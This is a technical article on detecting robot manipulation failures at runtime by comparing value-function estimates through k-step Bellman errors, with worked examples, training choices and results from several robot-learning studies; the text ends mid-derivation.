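# Detecting Robot Policy Failures at Runtime with Value Functions and Multi-Step Bellman Targets

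## Policies, value functions and Bellman targets

Runtime failure detection means recognizing that a robot's current attempt is going wrong while the robot is still working. It matters especially for robots controlled by a neural network, because the network outputs a next movement in every situation, even after the task has failed. One kind of detector adds a second network, called a value function, which uses the robot's camera images to estimate how well the rest of the task should go. A simple calculation then compares the estimate from a moment ago with what has happened since. If the robot has made much less progress than that estimate implied, something has probably gone wrong, and the robot can stop and try another approach.

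Suppose a robot arm tries to lift an object by its handle, but the handle is more slippery than it looks and slides free after the gripper closes. The arm rises anyway. Du, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) use a slippery handle to explain their detector in *To Err is Robotic*, and they saw similar behavior in their experiments. After a failed grasp in simulation, the unmonitored robot would hover over the dropped object with its gripper closed. On a real arm whose only camera was at the wrist, a bad reach could push the object out of view, and the robot then kept reaching toward an empty part of the table.

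Du and colleagues at Stanford University described the value-function check in June 2024 as part of a method called Bellman-Guided Retrials. The check is meant to stop a poor strategy before the robot does something it cannot undo, such as knocking the object off the table. After an alarm, the arm withdraws and tries again, steering away from what just failed. The method runs on top of an existing controller and needs no external reward signal or human monitoring. It learns what normal progress looks like from the same demonstrations used to train the controller.

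### Why the robot carries on

The robot's controller is a policy, a function that takes what the robot observes and returns an action. π(a|s) is the probability that the policy π chooses action a in state s. The state is roughly what the cameras and joint sensors report at that moment. The policy being monitored is called the base policy. A rollout is one complete attempt at the task, from the start until success or the time limit.

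Policies of this kind usually come from imitation. A person steers the robot through the task many times, and the recordings supply pairs of states and actions. Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, fits a network to those pairs. A common loss for continuous actions is the squared distance between the demonstrator's action and the network's, averaged over the recordings (Santana, 2025, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*). The loss doesn't measure whether the robot lifts the object, so a network can score very well on it and still drop things. A small error in an action can also lead to observations that no demonstration covered. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives a misaligned grasp as an example.

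Such observations are out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the data that trained the network. A gripper closed on nothing is OOD for many policies because their training data contains few failures. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), another survey, describes most robot datasets as strongly biased toward successful demonstrations, with failed attempts often thrown away. For their simulated lifting task, Du and colleagues deliberately rejected slow grasps and any recording that showed a grasp mistake. The policy therefore has no example of what to do with an empty gripper and has to extrapolate. If the resulting action is bad, the next state is even less like the training data. Santana describes how small errors compound in this way until the robot is far from anything the demonstrator did.

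In *LIBERO-RECOVER*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,178 situations in which a policy had actually failed in simulation, and tested six recent policies on them. The average success rate fell from 38.3% before the failure to 5.0% after it on the LIBERO-Object task suite, and from 26.2% to 0.3% on the larger LIBERO-100 suite. The leading policies come close to 100% on the standard versions of these benchmarks, where every run starts from a clean initial state.

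Larger models have not solved the problem. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs actions. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports a test in which a VLA still made its grasping motion toward the usual place of a bottle of salad dressing after the bottle had been removed from the scene. Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak (2025), in *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model*, describe the policy that won the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest in 50 simulated household tasks, with a score of 26%. They list the lack of recovery demonstrations among their main difficulties, and they added hand-written rules for common mishaps such as the gripper closing by accident.

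Many policies also output an action chunk, a short sequence of actions that the robot executes before it queries the policy again. Du and colleagues used a policy that predicted 24 steps and executed 16. Their real arm ran at 20 steps per second, so the policy received new observations only every 0.8 seconds. If the handle slipped early in a chunk, the robot still executed the rest. Liu and colleagues found that recovery success fell as chunk length increased from 4 to 32 steps.

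The Stanford policy took no history as input either. It computed each new chunk from only the current images and the current position of the arm and gripper, so it had no record that the object had been in the gripper a second earlier. A value-function monitor keeps such a record, reduced to a single number.

### Return, value and the Bellman equation

The number comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical feedback on its behaviour. At each step t the robot receives a reward rₜ, a number that scores the step. The return is the total reward from now until the end of the rollout:

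Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 1 every reward counts in full.

A return is a fact about one rollout, and nobody knows it until the rollout is over. The value function is the corresponding forecast. V(s) is the average return over all the ways things might go if the robot starts in state s and follows the policy from there:

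V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s]

where E stands for that average. The forecast belongs to a policy as much as to a state. In an example of Santana's, three ways of continuing from the same state bring returns of 5, 10 and −5. Under a policy that takes them 10%, 30% and 60% of the time, the state has a value of 0.5. Under a policy that takes them 20%, 70% and 10% of the time, its value is 7.5.

Because the return is a running sum, one can peel off its first term: Gₜ = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁. Taking averages on both sides gives the Bellman equation, which carries the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

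V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]

Here s′ is the state after s. The value of a state is the reward for the next step plus the discounted value of the state that follows, averaged over the actions the policy might choose and their possible outcomes. This is a consistency condition on forecasts, because correct forecasts from successive moments must agree on average after accounting for the rewards in between.

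In any single rollout there is no averaging. The robot moves from sₜ₋₁ to one particular sₜ and collects one reward. The sum rₜ₋₁ + γV(sₜ) is the one-step Bellman target, and it amounts to a second estimate of the value of sₜ₋₁, with the benefit of one step of hindsight. The same construction works over a longer stretch. The k-step Bellman target consists of the rewards from the last k steps plus the value estimate of the state the robot has now reached:

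yₜ = rₜ₋ₖ + γrₜ₋ₖ₊₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₜ₋₁ + γᵏV(sₜ)

The k-step Bellman error is the old estimate minus this target, V(sₜ₋ₖ) − yₜ. A positive error means the run went worse than the old estimate predicted. The look-back, k, is the number of steps between the two estimates.

Reinforcement learning ordinarily uses the gap between a value estimate and its Bellman target to correct the value function. A runtime monitor instead keeps the value function fixed and treats the gap as a sign of a problem with the robot's behavior. This inference is only as reliable as the value function, because errors in the value estimates can also produce a gap.

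### Value as steps remaining

The equations hold for any reward. Du and colleagues make them easy to interpret by assigning a reward of −1 to every state short of success and 0 to the success state, and by setting γ = 1. The return is then minus the number of steps the robot still needs, and V(s) is minus the expected number of steps left. The k-step target simplifies to V(sₜ) − k.

In the example of the arm with the slippery handle, the value function estimates that success is 60 steps away as the gripper closes, so V = −60. Twenty steps later, 40 steps should remain, but the handle has slipped and the new estimate is 58. The target is −20 − 58 = −78, and the Bellman error is −60 − (−78) = 18. The error is 18 steps because the robot took 20 steps but got only 2 steps closer to success.

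Other outcomes of the same 20 steps give other errors:

| Estimated steps left after 20 steps | 20-step target | Bellman error | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | −50 | −10 | The robot is ahead of the prediction |
| 40 | −60 | 0 | Progress matches the prediction |
| 58 | −78 | 18 | Almost no progress |
| 60 | −80 | 20 | No progress at all |
| 75 | −95 | 35 | Success is further away than before |

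A robot that stands still has an error equal to k. A larger error means the robot has undone earlier work, for example by dropping an object that rolls away and has to be retrieved. Small positive errors are common and harmless, because V is an average and many successful rollouts are slightly slower than average. At 20 steps per second, the comparison spans one second, the look-back that Du and colleagues generally used.

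With discounting, the value would no longer be proportional to the number of steps left. With γ = 0.9 and the same reward of −1 per step, a state 60 steps from success has a value of −9.98 and a state 40 steps from success has a value of −9.85. Twenty steps of progress would change the value by only 0.13, and a network's estimation error could easily exceed that. A discount factor closer to 1 reduces the problem, but with no discounting each step changes the value by the same amount wherever in the task it falls.

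Steps-to-go values also appear in large robot models. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) train a value function for *π∗0.6*, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, to predict minus the number of steps to success. They apply no discount and divide by the task's maximum length, so values run from −1 to 0. They use the value function to improve the policy during training. This requires the advantage of an action, which is how much better or worse the action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. They estimate the advantage as the multi-step target minus the earlier value, which is the k-step Bellman error with the sign reversed. The error of 18 above therefore corresponds to an advantage of −18 before rescaling.

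This formulation treats the robot's current observation as the complete state of the world, a simplification that Amin and colleagues acknowledge. Sometimes the observation is incomplete. In one household task from Larchenko and colleagues' work, a robot holding a radio at the start looks the same as a robot holding it at the end. A value function that receives only the current images must predict the same number of remaining steps for both moments, so it will be wrong about at least one.

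### Unfamiliar states and the monitor

After a slip, the value function has to extrapolate just as the policy does, because the successful demonstrations it learned from include no example of a gripper closed on air. Du and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of failure detectors, because the observations that degrade the policy can also degrade the model meant to catch its mistakes. In the worked example, the network might happen to output −40 for the image of the dropped object, in which case the error would be zero and the monitor would not flag the failure.

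Comparing estimates several steps apart partly solves this problem. The state from k steps ago probably dates from before the slip and still resembles the demonstrations, so the earlier estimate of 60 steps is fairly reliable even if the current estimate of 58 is not. A detector that scores only the current image has no earlier estimate to compare against.

The newer estimate can still be wrong on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. Du and colleagues report from observation that OOD mistakes cause drastic, easily detectable inconsistencies in the value estimates. In their example, a plastic lime slips out of the gripper three times, and the comparison crosses zero a few frames after each slip. The Bellman equation does not guarantee such inconsistencies. It implies that the average error is zero when the value function is right and the robot behaves like the policy behind the estimates, but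 it does not determine what a network will output for an image unlike any in its training data.

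## Training the value function

A value function for monitoring can predict the number of steps left, the fraction of the task already done, or the probability that the rollout will succeed. The k-step check can compare two estimates of any of these, but the values follow a different pattern in a healthy rollout depending on which one is predicted. The choice also affects which recordings are useful for training, because a failed rollout is easy to label as a failure but has no obvious number of steps left.

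### What to predict

Suppose that lifting the object with the slippery handle normally takes 100 steps. The gripper closes after 40 steps, and 80% of the rollouts that get this far succeed. The three predictions might then develop as follows:

| Prediction | As the gripper closes | 20 steps later, healthy | 20 steps later, after a slip | Bellman error after the slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to go | −60 | −40 | −58 | 18 |
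| Fraction done | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Success probability | 0.80 | 0.80 on average | 0.50 | 0.30 |

In a healthy rollout, the steps-to-go value rises by 1 per step and the fraction done rises by 1/100 per step. The success probability has no expected change. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) proves this for a forecast that uses everything observed so far. If an improvement were predictable, a correct forecast would already include it. The estimate still changes within individual rollouts, rising to 1 in those that succeed and falling to 0 in those that fail, but these changes average to zero. Because the only reward is 1 for success at the end, the k-step Bellman target in the middle of a rollout is the estimate k steps later, and the error is the amount by which the estimate has fallen.

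If the robot stalls for 20 steps, the steps-to-go error over those steps is 20. A success-probability network that receives only the current image gives the same output throughout the stall because the scene doesn't change, so its error is zero. Wu and colleagues' definition of success probability avoids this by conditioning on the whole history. But their network receives only a sliding window of recent observations, so once a stall fills the window, the output can't reflect how long the stall has lasted.

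Fraction done depends on the steps already taken as well as the steps left, so it isn't just a rescaling of steps to go. Suppose two demonstrations reach the same state with 40 steps left, one after 20 steps and the other after 60. The steps-to-go label is 40 in both, but the fraction done is 0.33 in the first and 0.60 in the second. Strictly, a value function depends only on what comes next, so the Bellman equation holds only approximately for fraction done.

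Labels based on elapsed time (t/T) also keep rising during fumbles, such as when a demonstrator drops the object and picks it up again. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) treats this as a defect and trains on recordings with annotated retries. It tests whether the value falls when an attempt goes wrong and rises again as the robot recovers. Failure detection depends on the same fall in value, so anyone who trains on t/T should either remove demonstrations with fumbles or label them differently.

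### The recipe for successful demonstrations

Du and colleagues train only on successful demonstrations and assume that the last frame of each one shows success, so nobody has to label rewards. Each earlier frame's position in the recording then determines its return. This is Monte Carlo training, in which the target for each frame is the return that followed it in a finished rollout.

The network consists of an image encoder and a small multilayer perceptron (MLP), a stack of fully connected layers. It outputs a probability for each of 50 bins, each covering 2% of the task. For a frame at step t of a demonstration with T steps, the training code assigns a third of the target probability to the bin matching t/T and a third to each of its two neighbors. A frame at 40% of the demonstration thus has a target spread evenly over 38%, 40% and 42%. Du and colleagues had more success spreading the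 target this way than using a single bin. It also gives broader output distributions, which their alarm rule uses as a measure of uncertainty.

Unlike the policy, the value function receives only camera images, without the arm and gripper readings, because it could otherwise learn to judge progress by the gripper's height. In a normal lift, a higher gripper means more progress, but after a slip the empty gripper still rises along the same path, so a network that relied on height would predict steady progress. Leaving out these readings also removes the gripper width, which could show that the fingers have closed on nothing. Du and colleagues did not test a version that keeps the width.

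The researchers trained value functions on three main datasets. For a simulated shower caddy with several places to grasp, people steered the robot through 500 demonstrations, and the value function trained for 10,000 gradient steps. For simulated lifting, a script with access to the simulator's exact state produced 3,600 demonstrations with 100 objects, and training took 400,000 steps. For the real arm, they used about 600 demonstrations with more than ten toy kitchen objects and trained for 120,000 steps. They then tried several saved versions of the value function in the complete system and kept the one with the most stable results. This requires trial runs on the robot or in simulation, so the demonstrations alone aren't quite enough to reproduce the method.

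Anyone who implements the method also has to convert units. The formulas in the paper count steps, but the network predicts a fraction of the task. The paper describes a comparison between the change in the network's output and k, without giving the conversion. Dividing k by the typical length of a demonstration provides it:

expected gain in fraction done = k / T

With k = 20, a healthy rollout should gain 0.20 (ten bins) in a 100-step task and 0.10 (five bins) in a 200-step task. A program that compared the gain in bins directly with 20 would raise false alarms throughout both. The length of the current rollout is unknown until it ends, so T has to be an average, and the conversion is less accurate when demonstrations vary a lot in length. Training on T − t avoids the problem, but the designer then has to choose a maximum number of steps for the bins to cover.

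### The expert's value or the policy's

A value function predicts the results of a particular policy, and this one is trained on recordings of the expert. Du and colleagues argue that it should approximate the value of both the expert and the policy that imitates the expert. This is reasonable if the imitating policy works at the same pace as the expert.

Suppose instead that the policy takes 125 steps for a task that takes the expert 100. In 20 steps it makes the progress the expert makes in 16, so a healthy rollout has a Bellman error of 4. With a look-back of 50 steps, the error is 10. This error grows in proportion to the look-back k, so a longer look-back doesn't average it out. The risk of false alarms is greatest when the demonstrations are unusually fast, as in the simulated lifting dataset, where the script had access to the exact state and the researchers discarded slow grasps.

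A simple remedy is to run the policy several times, measure the average error on the successful rollouts, and have the monitor subtract it before applying a threshold. Another remedy is to add the policy's own rollouts to the training data. Amin and colleagues do this for π∗0.6, whose value function starts from human demonstrations and shifts toward a weighted mixture of the demonstrations and the learned policy as robot data accumulates. After each round of data collection, they restart from the original pretrained value function instead of the latest one, which they found avoids drift.

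Even at equal speed, a value function trained only on successes ignores the chance of failure. In the example, it predicts 60 remaining steps as the gripper closes, although a fifth of the rollouts will never finish. This omission is acceptable for the k-step check, which needs a standard of normal progress, but it would make the value function a poor basis for deciding whether to start a risky task.

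### Learning from failures too

Training the value function on failed rollouts reduces its need to extrapolate after a slip. For this reason, Wu and colleagues recommend this approach over using progress models trained on expert demonstrations. However, it is difficult to decide what value to assign to each frame of a failed rollout.

Amin and colleagues keep the reward of −1 per step but subtract a large constant at the end of a failed rollout. They convert each frame's return into a target over 201 bins. The resulting value combines the time remaining with the risk of failure. If a failure counts as −500, a state with a 90% chance of success and 60 steps to go has a value of 0.9 × (−60) + 0.1 × (−500) = −104. If the chance of success falls to 80%, the value becomes −148. The monitor registers a loss of 44 steps, although the robot might be moving at its normal speed. This sensitivity to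 risk is useful in a failure detector, but its strength depends on the penalty the designer chooses.

Another option is to discount success and label every failed frame 0. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026) uses a discount of 0.99 per step, so a frame 60 steps before the end of a successful rollout is labeled 0.55. The study also stores the elapsed fraction of the rollout as a baseline. This is a sensible precaution for any value function, since a network can appear to predict success while mostly tracking elapsed time.

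Learning values from both successes and failures predates the k-step check. Gokmen, Ho and Khansari (2023) introduced Behavioral Cloning Value Approximation in *Asking for Help*, for robots that opened latched doors in office buildings. They trained it on about 2,900 successful demonstrations and three quarters of roughly 9,000 policy rollouts, labelled by people as successes or failures. The rollouts came from more than 100 versions of the policy over several months. The training target is +1 for a success and −1 for a failure, discounted toward zero for frames further from the end. The policy and the value function share an image encoder, but the policy learns its actions only from the demonstrations.

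Gokmen and colleagues tried three ways of measuring distance from the end of a rollout: elapsed time, robot movement and change in the image. Image change worked best. Elapsed time did slightly worse, perhaps because it assigns different labels to nearly identical frames when the robot stands still. The robot asks for help when its value stays below −0.15 for 20 frames, or two seconds. This rule doesn't compare the value with an earlier estimate.

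On more than 2,000 held-out real rollouts, 86% of the alarms were correct (precision), and the alarms caught 81% of the failures (recall). A classifier that gave every frame in a rollout the same label reached 73% precision and 74% recall. The paper's introduction calls the other 14% the share of successful rollouts with a needless alarm, but it appears to be the share of alarms that were false. The reported accuracy of 89% implies that about a third of the rollouts failed and that roughly 7% of the successful ones had a false alarm. The researchers chose the alarm settings on these same rollouts, so the results are slightly optimistic. A stricter setting caught 97% of the failures, but false positives rose to 57%.

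A value function trained on old rollouts may also reflect earlier policies rather than the current one. Gokmen and colleagues assume that each new policy is better than the last, which would make values learned from earlier policies a lower bound on the current policy's values. Under their rule, values that are too low lead to unnecessary requests for help. If a new policy is worse in some situation, the bound fails there and the robot may ask for help too late.

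### Monte Carlo or temporal-difference training

Monte Carlo training labels every frame according to how its rollout ended. Temporal-difference (TD) training uses the network's estimate for the next step as the target, except at the last step, where it uses the real outcome.

Suppose ten rollouts pass through a state with a firm grasp and eight of them succeed. One of the two failures began with an unusual approach that no other rollout used. Monte Carlo training labels that approach 0, while TD training labels it about 0.8 because it led to a state from which eight of ten rollouts succeeded. The TD label is better if the approach had nothing to do with the later failure. But TD targets come from a network that is still learning, and its errors can spread from one step to another. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* avoids TD training partly because of this instability. Amin and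 colleagues also chose Monte Carlo training, which they call simple and highly reliable, though they acknowledge that a method that can learn about one policy from another's data could do better.

*Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) compares the two for predicting whether a VLA will succeed. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower scores are better. The sequential version scores the forecast f(hₜ) at each step t, where hₜ is the history up to that step.

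Their central theorem identifies the forecast with the best possible score. For a given history, the expected score has two parts:

E[(f − Y)² | hₜ] = Var(Y | hₜ) + (f − E[Y | hₜ])²

The outcome Y is 1 if the robot succeeds and 0 if it fails. The expected squared error of a forecast f is the variance of Y given the history hₜ, plus the squared difference between f and E[Y | hₜ]. No forecast can reduce the variance, so the best forecast is E[Y | hₜ], the probability of success given the history. This is also the value function for a reward of 1 at success. If the true probability is 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected squared error of 0.21, and a forecast of 0.9 has an expected squared error of 0.25. For general rewards, the best forecast of the total is the reward collected so far plus the expected reward still to come.

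The theorem doesn't favor TD training, since Monte Carlo training with a squared error aims at the same function. Wu and colleagues prove that one-step TD training also reaches it under ideal conditions. Any advantage has to come from how the methods behave with limited data. For each rollout, the TD loss is

(f(h₁) − f⁻(h₂))² + … + (f(h_T₋₁) − f⁻(h_T))² + (f(h_T) − y)²

where y is the observed outcome and f⁻ is a copy of the network that training updates only occasionally, which keeps the targets stable. The last term matters because without it a network could reach zero loss by predicting the same number everywhere.

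The experiments cover four VLAs in simulation and on two kinds of real arm, a WidowX and a Franka. The simulated benchmark, LIBERO-10, has ten long tasks. In each of 21 random splits, the predictor trained on 210 rollouts from seven tasks, and the other three tasks were unseen. The main comparison uses SAFE, an earlier detector that applies a small network to a VLA's internal features. The table gives the results on unseen tasks for its recurrent version, which keeps a memory of earlier steps:

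| Policy and test | Brier, SAFE's training | Brier, TD | AUROC, SAFE's training | AUROC, TD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.255 | 0.218 | 0.690 | 0.651 |
| OpenVLA, WidowX | 0.213 | 0.153 | 0.700 | 0.708 |
| UniVLA, LIBERO | 0.162 | 0.100 | 0.681 | 0.643 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.148 | 0.163 | 0.859 | 0.855 |
| π0-FAST, Franka | 0.288 | 0.215 | 0.567 | 0.684 |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.172 | 0.097 | 0.650 | 0.829 |

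AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a random failure a higher failure score than a random success. TD training improved the Brier score in five of the six comparisons but improved AUROC in only three, one of them by less than 0.01. On new rollouts of the tasks seen in training, it improved the Brier score in all six and AUROC in four. TD training therefore made the probabilities more accurate but did not always help the detector separate failures from successes. The results also varied a lot with the choice of tasks. For π0 with SAFE's original training, the standard deviation of AUROC on unseen tasks was 0.205.

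The gains were more consistent when the predictor received only the VLA's action probabilities. Both measures improved on unseen tasks in all five available comparisons, and for UniVLA the AUROC rose from 0.544 to 0.702. This version is useful when a company provides access to a policy's outputs but not its internal features.

MLP predictors, which have no memory of earlier steps, had lower AUROC on unseen tasks with TD training than with ordinary outcome labels in all six comparisons. On the Franka arm, AUROC fell from 0.588 to 0.512, close to chance. The value function in Bellman-Guided Retrials also has no memory, so these results give little reason to expect that TD training alone would improve it. On the WidowX arm, SAFE's original MLP, which adds up scores over time, had the highest AUROC on unseen tasks, at 0.832.

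TD training also needs relevant data. A predictor trained on OpenVLA's LIBERO rollouts reached an AUROC of only 0.537 on the WidowX arm, compared with 0.730 for the same kind of predictor trained on WidowX data. Its Brier score was 0.413, worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 0.5 would get. When Francis-Meretzki and colleagues removed failed rollouts from the training set, AUROC on unseen tasks fell from 0.829 with all the failures to 0.770 with 30% of them and 0.595 with 10%. The paper's caption lists the model as π0-FAST, but the figures with all the failures included match those for π0. At either model's success rate, 10% of the failures is fewer than ten rollouts.

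The two kinds of training can also be done in sequence. *Value as Memory* (2026) first trains a value network on t/T from successful demonstrations, then adapts it with TD training on rollout outcomes. A team that starts with only demonstrations could do the same, adding failures as the robot produces them.

### Rollouts cut off at the time limit

In most datasets, a rollout that reaches the time limit counts as a failure. Suppose a robot drops a bowl, picks it up again and is about to place it on the plate when time runs out. Every frame then gets a failure label, including frames that look just like the final seconds of a success. This truncation bias makes the value function underestimate what the policy could do with more time. If the values for recovery states are too low, a monitor can raise an alarm just as the robot is recovering.

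The label is correct if the robot has a fixed deadline and the network receives the time left as an input. A network that receives only the current image lacks this information. Bellman-Guided Retrials avoids the problem because all of its demonstrations end in success, but the problem arises once the training data includes the policy's own failures.

Wang, Bowden and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation*, address it with a different Bellman equation. In control theory, a liveness problem asks whether a system will ever reach a desired set of states. Their value runs in the opposite direction from the others in this section, from −1 at success to 1 for a state from which the robot never succeeds:

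V(s) = (1 − γ) + γ min{l(s), V(s′)}

Here l(s) is −1 if the task is complete and 1 otherwise, and s′ is the next state. The usual equation adds up rewards, but this one takes the smaller (more optimistic) of two numbers and moves it slightly toward 1. On a successful rollout, a state n steps before the end has a value of 1 − 2γⁿ. With the discount of 0.993 used for one of the simulated tasks, the value is −0.31 at 60 steps from success and −0.51 at 40 steps.

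Training has two stages. The first applies the equation to successful rollouts only. The second applies it to all rollouts, with the first-stage value in place of l(s). If a timed-out rollout passes through a state that resembles part of a success, the minimum selects the low first-stage value of that state, which then propagates to earlier states. Later states that resemble no success stay at 1. In practice no two camera images are identical, so which states count as a match depends on how the network generalizes across images.

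Wang and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks, one with a bowl and one with a square nut and a peg, and on real cloth folding by a human operator. They trained on 200 rollouts for each simulated task and 150 for the cloth, half of which timed out. For the stretch of frames leading to success, they measured the share for which the network predicts completion within the length of that stretch. For timed-out rollouts, they measured the share of frames for which it predicts more steps than the task normally takes.

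| Task | Frames judged correctly | Liveness | TD | Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl | On the way to success | 98.0% | 76.7% | 70.1% |
| Bowl | In timed-out rollouts | 92.4% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Square nut | On the way to success | 72.8% | 59.4% | 56.3% |
| Square nut | In timed-out rollouts | 89.1% | 92.7% | 93.4% |
| Cloth | On the way to success | 64.3% | 23.9% | 20.0% |
| Cloth | In timed-out rollouts | 92.3% | 6.4% | 99.1% |

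The liveness method is much better than Monte Carlo training at recognizing that success is within reach, but worse at recognizing failure. On the bowl task, it misjudges 7.6% of timed-out frames, compared with 0.1% for Monte Carlo training. Some of those frames may have been recoverable, but the labels don't identify which ones. The success measure also favors optimistic predictions, since a network that always predicted five steps to go would score almost perfectly on it.

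Training with multi-step Bellman targets suits policies that often recover from mistakes. In the square nut task, the robot could not recover after dropping the nut, and successful and failed rollouts looked alike until something went wrong. As a result, optimistic value estimates spread to states where they were too high. For a policy that rarely recovers, Monte Carlo training with failure labels is simpler and detects failures slightly better.

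Wang and colleagues used their value function to evaluate recorded rollouts, and a k-step monitor would first have to convert its output into steps to go:

steps to go = log((1 − V) / 2) / log γ

The conversion from values to steps is sensitive near a value of 1. With γ = 0.993, a value of 0.99 corresponds to about 750 steps and a value of 0.999 to about 1,080. A tiny change in the network's output could therefore look like a loss of hundreds of steps, so the monitor should cap the number of steps before it compares two estimates.

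## Computing the k-step check during a run

To compute the check, a program saves the value estimate at every step and compares the latest one with the one from k steps earlier. The estimates in between do not affect the result because they cancel in the sum of the single-step Bellman errors.

### Adding up the one-step errors

The Bellman error of a single step is the old estimate minus the one-step target:

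eₜ = V(sₜ₋₁) − rₜ₋₁ − γV(sₜ)

The next step's error, discounted once, is

γeₜ₊₁ = γV(sₜ) − γrₜ − γ²V(sₜ₊₁)

The first line contains −γV(sₜ) and the second contains +γV(sₜ), so the value of the middle state drops out of their sum. The same thing happens wherever two steps meet. Over k steps, only the two end estimates and the rewards between them remain:

eₜ₋ₖ₊₁ + γeₜ₋ₖ₊₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹eₜ = V(sₜ₋ₖ) − (rₜ₋ₖ + γrₜ₋ₖ₊₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₜ₋₁ + γᵏV(sₜ))

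The right-hand side is the k-step Bellman error. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues derive the same sum with the opposite sign in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) and use it to train simulated robots to run and stand up. The cancellation is exact only if the value function stays fixed throughout the window, as it does in a monitor that doesn't learn during the run.

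Suppose the network estimates 60, 59, 61, 58 and 58 steps left at five successive moments. With a reward of −1 per step and no discount, the four one-step errors are 0, 3, −2 and 1, which add up to 2. The first and last estimates alone give the same sum: −60 − (−4 − 58) = 2. The estimate of 61, which might come from a shadow across the object, raises one error and lowers the next. A monitor that checks single steps might react to it, but the four-step sum doesn't depend on it.

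A bad estimate distorts the k-step error when it is the newest or oldest in the window. If an estimate is 10 steps too pessimistic, the error is 10 too high when that estimate is the newest and 10 too low k steps later, when it is the oldest. One bad image can therefore cause a false alarm and, about a second later, hide a real failure.

A real setback adds to the error for k steps and then leaves the window. If the robot drops the object but immediately resumes normal progress, the error returns to zero after k steps, even though the robot never makes up the lost time. If it stalls, each new step adds another 1 to the error. The check also can't distinguish a robot that drops an object and retrieves it within the window from one that works slowly throughout, because both may have the same two estimates.

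### Separating actions from chance

With an exact value function, the error has a precise relation to the quality of the robot's actions. Let Q(s, a) be the average return if the robot takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. The advantage of the action is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The next state can vary even for a given action. Schulman and colleagues show that the average of r + γV(s′) − V(s) over the possible next states is the advantage, A(s, a). The one-step Bellman error has the opposite sign, so its average is −A(s, a).

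In any particular rollout, the next state may be better or worse than this average. Pan and Schökopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, measure the difference as

B(s, a, s′) = V(s′) − E[V(s′) | s, a]

They compare it to a lottery in which two people each pick their favorite numbers and one wins. Neither choice was better, so the winner's gain is all luck. Their derivation treats the environment as an imaginary second player that chooses the next state, and B is the advantage of that player's choice.

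The one-step error is then −(A + γB), and the k-step error is the discounted sum:

V(sₜ₋ₖ) − yₜ = −[(Aₜ₋ₖ + γBₜ₋ₖ) + γ(Aₜ₋ₖ₊₁ + γBₜ₋ₖ₊₁) + … + γᵏ⁻¹(Aₜ₋₁ + γBₜ₋₁)]

If every action has only one possible outcome, all the B terms are zero and the error is exactly minus the discounted sum of the advantages.

As a numerical example, suppose a grasp takes a single step, and a policy grips the handle at its center half the time and near its edge the other half. The task takes 50 more steps on average after the policy chooses the center and 70 after it chooses the edge, so V = −60 before the choice and the edge grip has an advantage of −10. The edge grip holds three times out of four, and 59 steps then remain. Otherwise the handle slips and 99 remain.

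| Result of the edge grip | Bellman error | Part due to the action | Part due to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The handle holds | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| The handle slips | 40 | 10 | 30 |

The robot chose an equally poor grip in both rows, but the error is zero when the grip happens to work. The check therefore measures how the attempt is going rather than how good the robot's decisions were. That is usually the right thing to monitor, since there is little reason to stop a robot that has a firm hold on the object.

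Pan and Schölkopf point out that the decomposition holds for any sequence of actions, whichever policy chose them, so it also applies when the value function comes from an expert and the robot runs a slower imitation. The advantages are then relative to the expert's average behavior, so the imitation's average advantage is negative. The policy that takes 125 steps instead of 100 has an average advantage of −0.2 per step, which accounts for the error of 4 over 20 steps.

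### Causes of a positive error

When Du and colleagues had a robot open a tool cabinet, poor actions caused many of the failures. The robot often pushed the door handle too close to its pivot, where turning it takes excessive force, and got stuck. Further pushes brought the door no closer to opening, so the error would climb toward k if the estimates were accurate. The monitor detected the slowdown and pulled the arm back. On the next attempt, the robot often pushed at a point with better leverage.

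Bad luck after a sensible action can produce as large an error as a poor action. The two causes also occur together. If a handle slips out of the gripper by chance early in an action chunk, the remaining steps of the chunk are poor actions because the gripper is now empty.

A positive error can also reveal a fact about the scene that the cameras couldn't show. Du and colleagues build their method around this case. They model each scene as having a hidden variable z, such as the slipperiness of a handle, that stays fixed for the whole rollout and affects how objects respond and what reward the robot receives. In their simulated shower-caddy task, an invisible barrier kept the gripper from reaching around two of the places to grasp. The images looked the same as in training, so the value function could not predict the obstruction.

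A hidden cause of failure, such as a slippery handle, persists from one attempt to the next, unlike bad luck. Suppose one handle in ten is slippery, and a grip fails 90% of the time on a slippery handle and 10% of the time on an ordinary one. The probability that the handle is slippery rises from 10% to 50% after one slip and to 90% after a second. A single alarm gives the same error whether the cause is a slippery handle or bad luck, so the history of alarms is more useful than any one alarm for choosing what the robot tries next.

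The fourth possible cause is an error in the value function itself. Let Δ(s) be the network's estimate minus the true value. Then

measured error = true error + Δ(sₜ₋ₖ) − γᵏΔ(sₜ)

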